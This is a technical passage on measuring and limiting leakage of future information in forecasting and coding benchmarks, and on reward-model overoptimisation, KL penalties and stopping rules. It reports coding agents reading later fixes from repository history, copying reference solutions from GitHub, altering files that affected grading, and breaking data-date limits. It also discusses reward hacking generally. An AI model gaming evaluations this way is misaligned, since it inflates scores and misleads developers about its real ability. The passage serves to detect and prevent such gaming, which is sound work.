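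Even a weak memory of the outcome can inflate a model's score. Zhang and Stadie treat a leaked forecast as a blend of the true outcome and the forecast the model would have made without the leak. If that forecast was 40% for an event that happened, the squared-error loss is 0.36. Moving halfway towards the truth raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the loss to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the possible reduction. The gain is largest for events that surprised forecasters and that the training data covered well.

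To validate the method, they planted leakage in a model. They trained two copies of it on the same 95 million tokens, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. A single such document lowered the Brier loss by about 0.01, and 64 lowered it by 0.063. Questions without such documents showed no effect. The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 in the copy that had seen outcomes and 0.012 in the other, so the method detected the leak. However, it overestimated the leak's size, as the true average inflation per question was only 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", and the model had learned to lean towards "no", which made its later forecasts worse and widened the jump.

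The method found one clear sign of leakage in commercial models, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). The control for that estimate was a set of forecasts that related OpenAI models had made in real time. With other companies' models as controls, the jump was 0.034 and not significant. Five models that looked suspicious in the ordinary comparison showed no significant leakage after adjustment, although the tests could miss effects smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.1.

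An adjusted score is useful for judging a finished model, but the adjustment does not fix the reward used in training. Subtracting the same average from every answer's reward leaves the answers in the same order, so training would still favour the ones that drew on memory.

### Search results with the wrong date

Many forecasting models can search the web, and developers usually restrict the search to pages from before the as-of date, but later information can still get through. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, with results limited to January to September of that year. One result dated 14 January 2024 highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October. Website owners update pages without changing the publication date, and old articles appear beside new headlines and comments. Financial databases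 can also contain later information. In 2002, Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures.

Search ranking can leak later information even when every page has the right date. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned articles about American politics, probably because the search engine had learned the association from the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching a dated archive with a simple word-matching method or an older ranking model, although this gives poorer results.

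*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that filters search results by content instead of by date. In the paper's example, a Yahoo Finance page of historical share prices passes a date filter because its address and indexed date are old, but its table runs up to the present. A language model reads the search results and removes any that contain anything dated after the as-of date or reveal the answer. On 61 past questions, this lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100, with GPT-5.4 falling from 64 to 33. The comparison was with unrestricted search, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from information that a date filter would have missed.

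Content filters can put a model at a disadvantage or an advantage. A filter that is given the answer may remove a legitimate early article because it pointed to that answer, leaving the model with less evidence than a forecaster had at the time. Paleka and colleagues describe the opposite case, where an article was misleading when it first appeared and its publisher later corrected it. If the filter removes the corrected page, the model never sees the original mistake, so it looks more skilful than it would have if it had read the misleading version.

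### Questions that someone chose because they had resolved

A question can give away its answer simply by being in the dataset. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question had resolved by 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no".

Paleka and colleagues found that a dataset published by Halawi and colleagues in 2024 included questions whose answers could be inferred from the fact that they had already resolved. It contained questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, some with much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. If that question had resolved by 2024, the answer had to be "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who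 knew that they had resolved by August 2024. These shares are too small to explain a large gain in accuracy, but a model trained on such questions could learn that a distant deadline means "yes", which would make its forecasts worse on questions that are still open.

Questions that a language model writes from old news articles can be worse. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so a very specific question hints that the event occurred. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset were this specific, though they call the judgement subjective. Weak classifiers used such hints to answer more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly. Running a weak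 classifier on the question text alone is therefore a simple test for this kind of leak.

To fix this for questions from forecasting sites, developers should keep only those for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. That means selecting questions by their deadline and ignoring when they actually resolved. This removes the Sudan question and keeps a question about whether a war would begin before the end of 2023.

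### Task files that contain the fix

Programmers keep code in a repository, which stores earlier versions along with the current one. To make a task from an old bug, a developer restores the version from just before the fix. If the repository still holds the later versions, a coding agent can find the fix there. Containers for both SWE-bench and its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, leaked fixes in this way.

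*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) shows how reviewers can detect a model's use of later information. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was working on a bug in Django, a Python web framework. It searched the repository's history, found the later fix and wrote an identical repair, including the explanatory comments. GPT-5.4 read the transcript and flagged the match, because a model that had worked out the repair itself would be unlikely to write the same comments.

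An agent with internet access can also download the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved, or 48% of the benchmark's 731 tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of the 351. Copying therefore inflated its score by at most 114 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, because some of those might have failed on a second attempt even with GitHub available. The damage would have been greater if the score had been used as a training reward, because all 351 successes would have reinforced copying, including those on tasks the model could have solved unaided.

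The rate depends heavily on the model and the set-up. With network access open on the revised benchmark, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 (4%). *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites a report by Cursor, a coding-tool vendor, that one frontier model had retrieved the fix in most of its successful attempts. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Cursor's covers only successful attempts.

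Dan and colleagues kept agents from looking up the existing fix by removing later changes from the repository's history and blocking all network connections except the one to the language model. They also applied each finished repair to a fresh copy of the project before running the tests, because some agents had altered other files that affected the grade. Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark. The model could not have copied the fixes from GitHub during the run, but it may still have learned some of them in training.

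### Why an instruction is weak

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use only information from before the as-of date. However, the later facts remain in its weights, and it has no reliable record of when each one became public. Those facts are also the most useful for the answer, so if the reward depends only on being right, training will push the model to use them despite the instruction.

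In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured how well instructions and three other remedies work. They gave two Qwen models three tasks: ranking companies by stock returns over six months, predicting athletes' salaries after a change of team, and predicting the outcomes of American court cases. The models had to list the facts they relied on, with dates, and another language model checked whether each fact came from after the as-of date. Each cell in the table gives the share of facts from after that date, first for Qwen3-30B-A3B and then for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

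| Remedy | Share returns | Salaries | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.4%, 12.7% | 8.1%, 11.9% | 2.2%, 2.1% |
| Instruction and date-filtered search | 9.8%, 6.8% | 18.2%, 3.7% | 3.2%, 4.0% |
| Search, then removal of late claims | 1.7%, 1.5% | 2.6%, 0.7% | 0.1%, 0.8% |
| Training against leakage (TEMPO) | 2.5%, 2.4% | 3.7%, 1.7% | 0.7%, 0.6% |

Adding date-filtered search made leakage worse in four of the six cases. On salaries, it brought in reports of the actual contracts.

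Agents that collect their own data also break stated limits on how recent that data can be. In *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated investor asks an agent to build and backtest a trading strategy with data up to a given date. Agents delivered the strategy the investor wanted in 25 of 120 sessions. Only 15 of those 25 kept their data within the limit, and one of the 15 still used future information in its backtest. Programs found these errors by inspecting the data and code. Every session that the investor approved failed at least one of the programs' checks, so the investor's approval could not replace them.

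Telling a model not to use later information may help more when using it takes a visible action, such as reading a repository's history, because an agent can leave out that step. Recalling a share price involves no separate step to leave out. *Coding or Cheating?* cites evidence that coding agents look up recorded fixes less often if the prompt names the places where they must not look.

### Training the model to avoid later information

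TEMPO trains the model to follow the instruction. For each question, the model writes several answers. If any of them contains a late fact, the whole group receives a reward that depends only on leakage:

reward = exp(−0.5 × number of late facts)

An answer with no late facts earns 1, one with a single late fact earns 0.61, and one with two earns 0.37. The model earns a reward for accuracy only when every answer in the group is free of late facts. This prevents it from using late facts to earn more for a better forecast.

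Training with TEMPO cut leakage below the instruction-only level in all six cases. Removing late claims after the model had written its answer reduced leakage more than training did in five of the six, but it needs extra model calls for every question, while a model trained with TEMPO answers in one pass. Each method was more accurate than the other in three cases.

The measure counts only the facts that appear in a model's output. A model could draw on a memorised collapse in a company's share price, cite only an old report about the company's debts, and pass. TEMPO might encourage this, since it rewards correct answers about past events once the stated facts pass the check. Zhang and Stadie argue that the trained models really predict, because they beat a control score by 14% to 45%. But the control score came from the untrained model on different, more recent questions, so the difference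 could also come from memorised outcomes that the trained models used without stating them.

### Weakening or avoiding the memory

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, act on the memory directly. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model twice for each word it writes, once with the financial data and once with a prompt that encourages it to recall what happened. It then combines the scores the model gives each possible next word:

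adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose α is 0.5, "buy" scores 2 with the data and 4 from memory, and "hold" scores 1.5 with the data and 0 from memory. The adjusted scores are 1 for "buy" and 2.25 for "hold", so the decision changes from "buy" to "hold". The method raises α when the model is more confident about a share on a particular date than it usually is about that share. This helps separate memory of an event from a general belief, such as that Nvidia is a strong company.

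In a backtest over 2010 to 2020, FinCAD cut the average return of the most affected model by 67%. For the three larger of the five models, it changed the average Sharpe ratio in 2025, after their training cutoffs, by no more than 0.10. We would expect this pattern if the method removed mostly memory. Across eleven models, the rank correlation between backtest results and 2025 results rose from 0.78 to 0.85, a modest gain on a small sample. FinCAD requires access to the model's word scores, which many commercial services do not provide in full.

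Some researchers hide names and dates so that the model cannot recognise the event. This removes information that a real forecaster would have, and a description detailed enough for a good forecast may still identify the company or election.

A model trained only on text from before the as-of date cannot have memorised the outcome. Zhang and Stadie object that such a model is too outdated to substitute for a current one in an audit. This matters less if developers can train and deploy the older model itself, but they would then start from a weaker model, and a single training cutoff would not suit as-of dates spread over many years.

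The safest forecasting rewards for a current model come from questions about events after its release, where the model can search only an archive that ends at each question's as-of date. Few such questions exist at first. In October, a model released in June has only four months of them, and the developer must keep some back for the final test.

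## How far to optimise against a reward model fitted to old judgements

Even with clean records, a reward model gets less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers that the raters saw. Some optimisation against it usually helps, but too much makes the answers worse. The turning point depends on the reward model, the number of judgements it was fitted to and the optimisation method.

### An experiment with a model in place of the raters

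Finding the turning point directly would take a very large number of human ratings at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They defined its score as the true objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each small reward model and recorded the scores from both that model and the gold model.

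The average gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The small model's top-scoring answer out of 10 candidates was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 candidates, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 between the two answers, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, though. Out of 30,000 candidates, the top-scoring answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model's scores are also imperfect, since it scored this answer higher than "A sponge".

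Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed two simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, and R the gain in average gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b have to be fitted to measured gold scores, separately for each reward model and each method. Roughly, a measures how much early optimisation raises the gold score, and b measures how fast the gains shrink as optimisation continues.

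The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning it is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak is at ln d = a/b − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak (d) | a / 2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a² / 4b | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | about 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

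(One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.)

For best-of-n with the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats. Setting the formula for best-of-n divergence, ln n − (n−1)/n, equal to 4 gives the corresponding number of candidates, n.

| Candidates (n) | KL in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
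|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sampling 16 candidates gives 90% of the best possible gain and takes about a ninth of the compute of sampling 147. For reinforcement learning, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 would give a similar gain, 0.90, but at a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

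The team chose both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a rule, and today's models are far more capable.

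The shape of these curves is more useful than their numbers. The gold model and the models trained to imitate it shared an architecture, so they may also have shared faults that real raters would notice. The gold labels also contained no noise, unlike a bank's customer ratings. In a real project, nobody knows a and b before measuring true quality at several points.

### How the size of the record limits the gain

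More judgements also moved the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons instead of one barely lowered the loss on held-out pairs, from 0.686 to 0.684, but using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Guessing would give 0.693. The team found no simple formula for the effect of more data.

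Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They find that the attainable gain grows roughly like the square root of min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the most divergence that the developer allows. In their mathematical model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. Whatever method the developer uses, the average gain is then at most

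σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof derives the two limits separately. The limit from the KL budget uses a standard inequality, which holds for any function f of the outcome:

average of f under the new policy ≤ KL + ln(average of e^f under the old policy)

Let f be t × (reward − average reward), where t is any positive number. The old policy chose without knowing the rewards, so for normal rewards the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

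The limit from the data starts by counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. They say nothing about any other answer, because the rewards are independent, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. All the gain has to come from compared answers that are relevant to the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of Z, the advantage of the best of them over the average answer, or zero if none is better. For any positive t,

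e^(t × average of Z) ≤ average of e^(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2)

The left-hand step is Jensen's inequality. The right-hand step holds because the exponential of the largest value is at most the sum of all the exponentials, with 1 added for the case where Z is zero. Taking logarithms and choosing the t that minimises the bound gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

A developer can come within a constant factor of this bound by comparing every pair among √(2M) answers, which ranks them completely. Noisy labels lower the constant but don't change the form of the formula.

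The independence assumption is the doubtful one. Developers train reward models because a judgement about one answer carries over to similar answers, and only p accounts for that here. The case for the formula therefore depends mainly on the experiment.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When random noise reversed a third of the labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(ln M). √(ln M) fitted the larger proxies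 better. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but barely separate the two logarithmic formulas.

Either √(ln M) or ln M can be used to estimate how much ten times more data would help. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raised √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55, and going from 300,000 to 3 million would raise it to 3.86. The tenfold increase should therefore add about 30% as much improvement as the earlier 500-fold increase, or 37% if ln M is used instead. Both figures extrapolate beyond the tested range, but they suggest that a team with a large record should expect little improvement from adding more data of the same kind.

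A team that collects ten times more data also has to optimise harder to benefit from it. The useful KL budget rises by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means about ten times as many candidates. In this model, increasing either the data or the budget helps only if it was the tighter limit. With a real proxy, increasing the budget when data is the tighter limit can do harm.

The measured gains assume stopping at exactly the best n, which the researchers found using the gold score on the test prompts themselves. A developer without a gold model could not do this. The researchers also haven't tested the formula with human judgements or with a policy that training has changed.

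### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on recorded pairs of answers. It treats the model's own change in probability as the score:

implied reward of y = λ · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and a larger λ keeps the two closer together. DPO puts this score into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts π until the formula predicts the recorded preferences. DPO has no separate reward model, so a team might hope there is nothing to overoptimise.

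Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of λ. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. As the KL divergence grew, the share of comparisons the models won rose and then fell. With loose limits on KL, most runs with the largest model did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The decline began before the model had seen any pair twice, so repeated passes over the data can't explain it.

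Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as their formula, so the exact form remains uncertain. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline in quality with IPO. Correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimisation. GPT-4 was the only judge in the main experiments, so some of the measured quality may reflect its biases.

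Over-optimisation can happen because the recorded judgements don't determine how much probability a policy should give to unrated responses. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. A policy minimises the DPO loss as long as it treats those two answers alike. It can give each of them half the probability, or it can give nearly all of the probability to the third answer, which nobody has rated. Estimates from logs have the same weakness when a policy avoids every logged response.

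Developers can't rely on training statistics to decide when to stop optimising. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the quality of the summaries.

### When a KL penalty helps

In most reinforcement learning on a reward model, the main safeguard is the penalty λ × KL. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. With a penalty, the policy settled at a lower KL, where its gold score matched that of an unpenalised policy at the same KL. The penalty raised the proxy score at each KL, so the penalised run seemed better by that measure even though its gold score was no higher.

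Lambert states instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL. The difference matters in practice because, if the penalty is only a way of stopping, a developer who already stops at the right moment gains nothing from it. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings. Either way, the penalty is useful to anyone who can't check the policy often, because it limits how far the policy can drift during an unattended run.

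That protection depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero, while its true value is no better than the starting policy's.

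A policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence from the starting policy by occasionally producing hugely overrated outputs. Suppose the starting policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t², and a new policy raises that probability to 10/t. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, whatever t is. For t = 1,000, the new policy gets a reward above t on 1% of outputs, up from one in a million, and the KL is about 0.08 nats. For t = 100,000, it does so once in 10,000 outputs, and the KL is about 0.001 nats. The larger the error the policy exploits, the smaller the KL penalty. If the rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the inequality in the proof above shows that an increase of 10 would require a KL of at least 50 nats.

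By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit, provided that true quality has no upper bound. But they consider independence unlikely in practice, and the fall in gold scores in the earlier experiments also suggests that these conditions don't hold.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Both models' scores for ordinary chatbot answers were roughly normally distributed. For random text, one model's scores were also roughly normal and the other's were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. So heavy tails probably don't explain overoptimisation against reward models of this kind. However,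 the tests covered only two models and measured the tail of the reward, which is indirect evidence about the tail of the error.

Extreme values are more of a problem when rewards are taken straight from records. A reward model fitted to pairwise choices tends to give moderate scores, but raw profit, sales or page views can contain single cases thousands of times larger than the average. Limiting the reward to a fixed range stops a rare, overrated output from raising the average without limit, but the range still has to be narrow enough that such an output can't dominate the average.

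A stronger penalty might also do harm later. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of λ, then optimised each version against learned reward models. They measured true performance by accuracy on school mathematics problems. As λ rose from 0.31 to 1.00 to 2.38, their measure of accumulated hacking rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. This would mean that more cautious training on past data led to more hacking afterwards.

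This is weak evidence. Three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and the paper gives no standard errors. The measure divides rewards by their starting values, which makes it unstable when those values are near zero. The gap between proxy and true reward reached −3 million in one run, and the measure ignores negative gaps. The penalty in the second stage also depended on λ, so the experiment changed two things at once. The three models had almost the same entropy (a measure of how varied their outputs are) after DPO, which is evidence against Sahoo and colleagues' suggestion that caution narrows the range of outputs. The proof in their appendix implies that entropy rises with λ. A developer who plans two stages of training should check the second stage separately, but has no good reason yet to weaken the penalty in the first.

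### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Developers can also change the score itself by using an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same task with different random starts or different samples of the records. The models should agree where the records contain plenty of evidence, so disagreement suggests that the records contain too little evidence to support their scores.

Suppose three reward models give one reply scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and another reply scores of 4.0, 1.0 and 2.5. The second reply has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0. A pessimistic score, which takes the lowest of the three or subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation from the average, ranks the first reply higher. The policy then gets little reward for an answer that only one model overrates.

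Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Coste, Eisenstein and others in which ensembles and pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation. They also cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on an ordinary fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic reward succeeds, as long as the records cover the answers that matter. The main limit, which Eisenstein's group put in their paper's title, is that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

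Some hacking remains because pessimism protects against gaps in the records and accidents of fitting, but not against a fault that all the records share. If raters preferred long replies, three reward models fitted to their choices may score a padded reply 3.5, 3.6 and 3.4, so even the lowest score is high. Pessimism also penalises good answers of a new kind, because the reward models are likely to disagree about them. For the bank's reward model, that would include a first offer of a refund.

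Developers can make best-of-n selection less extreme by using soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random, favouring those with higher scores. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested it on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with an artificial proxy that was correct except among its top-scoring answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates and the fault limited to the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n at its best setting gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Finding that setting required true scores for a sample of answers.

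### A penalty based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues, who define a reasonable proxy by its correlation with the true reward under the starting policy, replace KL with a different measure of change, the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1, summed over all outputs y

The chi-squared cost is much more sensitive than the KL cost to outputs that the starting policy almost never produced. In the heavy-tailed example above, the KL cost shrank from 0.08 to 0.001 nats as the policy exploited rarer and larger errors. The chi-squared cost is about 100 in both cases.

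The correlation also gives a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the starting policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy then equals r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error, where the error has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can have an average error above √χ². Rearranging gives

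true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ) / r

For best-of-n, χ² is (n−1)²/(2n−1). With 16 candidates, χ² is 7.3, and if the proxy scores are normal, the winner is expected to score 1.77 standard deviations above the average. The formula then guarantees a true gain if the correlation r is above about 0.76. With 1,000 candidates, the expected proxy gain is 3.24 standard deviations, χ² is about 499, and r would have to exceed 0.989. Few reward models fitted to human choices are likely to come close to that. The true gain may well be positive at a lower correlation, but the formula does not guarantee it.

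The divergence is also hard to estimate for long texts because it depends on ratios of probabilities that become extreme over many tokens, so a few sampled answers can dominate the estimate. The weights in estimates from logs have the same problem. Measuring r requires true scores for outputs of the starting policy. If r is measured across easy and hard prompts together, it may overstate how well the proxy ranks answers to the same prompt.

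### When to stop

Even with these remedies, developers need a second measure of quality that they never use in training, such as blind comparisons by experienced staff or a real outcome like whether the customer had to write again.

Testing the policy with a second reward model takes less human effort than having people judge all its outputs. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preferences in half and fitted a reward model to each, one for training and one for testing. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the training model stopped carrying over to the test model. This comparison shows when the policy has begun to exploit chance patterns in the training half. It can miss a rater bias present in both halves, such as a preference for long answers, so people still need to check a sample of the outputs.

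Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so one set of measurements is enough. A developer collects answers to typical prompts, gives each a proxy score and a true score, and calculates the average true score of the answer that best-of-n would select at each n. With only a few measured values, the formula can estimate the rest, because R/d = a − b·d is a straight line in d. In the earlier example, gains of 0.64 at n = 4 and 0.90 at n = 16 place the peak near n = 150. Two noisy points are too few to rely on, because a measurement of 0.85 instead of 0.90 would move the estimated peak to about n = 45.

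Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method searches for the turning point in such a sample. It relies on their theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as n, the number of candidates, grows. The theorem fails for some bounded true rewards, although they state it for all of them. For example, suppose answers are good only if their proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The chance of selecting a good answer is then 61% with 3 candidates, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000. Before using the method, a developer should plot true quality against the proxy score and check that the curve changes direction no more than once.

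When training changes the weights, a workable procedure is:

1. Before training, fix the second measure, the prompts for it and the intervals between checks. For the bank's model, staff might compare its replies with the starting model's on 400 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which.
2. Check at equal numbers of training steps. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so equal steps are roughly equal distances in d. With DPO, make several checks in the first quarter of the data.
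3. At each check, save the model and record the proxy score, the KL and the second measure.
4. Stop when the second measure has failed to improve at two checks in a row, even if the proxy score is still rising, and go back to the last saved model that showed a clear improvement.
5. Test that model on prompts that neither training nor the checks have used, since the best of several measured scores is partly luck.

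With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so a fall of 2 points at one check is weak evidence of a real decline. The rule therefore requires a second check. Developers should also avoid using the second measure to adjust the reward or the training settings, because it then becomes part of what they are optimising.

When the results are unclear, it is better to stop early. By the formula for reinforcement learning, a policy has 95% of the maximum gain at half the peak's KL and 92% at twice the peak's KL. For best-of-n, the figures are 91% and 83%.

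## Correcting a score for the number of candidates tried

Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of the bank's model and has staff compare each one with the starting model on a fresh set of 400 prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so even if all 20 versions are equally good, the one with the highest win rate will look nearly 5 points better than it is. The problem is larger when a language model runs the search, because it can propose and score hundreds of prompts or trading rules overnight. To correct the winner's score, a developer needs the trial count, which is the number of candidates scored on the same data before anyone chose one.

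### How high luck reaches

The standard correction comes from finance. Bailey and López de Prado (2014) estimate the best score that N candidates without any skill would produce:

expected maximum ≈ σ × K(N), with K(N) = (1 − γ) · z(1 − 1/N) + γ · z(1 − 1/(N·e))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant) and e is about 2.718.

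The formula starts from z(1 − 1/N), the level that one candidate in N exceeds on average. The largest of many normal draws approximately follows a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution. The mean of this distribution, K(N), is that level plus γ times the distribution's width, which is z(1 − 1/(N·e)) − z(1 − 1/N).

For 100 trials, the two z values are 2.33 and 2.68, so K is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. If the trials' Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone is about 1.27. A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic, because over five years of data, chance gives the annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless rule a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45.

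| Trials (N) | K(N) | Best Sharpe ratio expected from luck (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.93 |

The highest score expected from luck alone rises slowly after the first hundred trials. Going from 100 trials to 10,000 raises it by only about half, so a strategy with a strong real advantage can still stand out.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

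A strategy that beats the expected maximum may still have done so by chance, so the deflated Sharpe ratio also takes account of sampling error. The developer records every trial, calculates the threshold S₀ = σ × K(N), and then computes

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (S − S₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 1)S²/4) )

S is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. γ₃ and γ₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns, and they increase the error for a strategy that earns small steady profits and occasionally takes a large loss.

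In the single-author preprint *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) applied this to strategies that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 built from daily share prices. The best of 102 recorded trials had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over 2017 to 2021, and the threshold was 1.21. Dividing both by √252, because a year has about 252 trading days, gives daily values of 0.1065 and 0.0762. With about 1,259 days and roughly normal returns, the fraction in the formula is 0.0303 × 35.5 / 1.003 = 1.07, and Φ(1.07) is 0.86. This matches the value he reports, which is below the 0.95 he required. With a threshold of zero, as if the strategy had been the only trial, the result would exceed 0.999.

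A value of 0.86 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would score below 1.69 in 86% of samples. It doesn't mean that the strategy has an 86% chance of being good.

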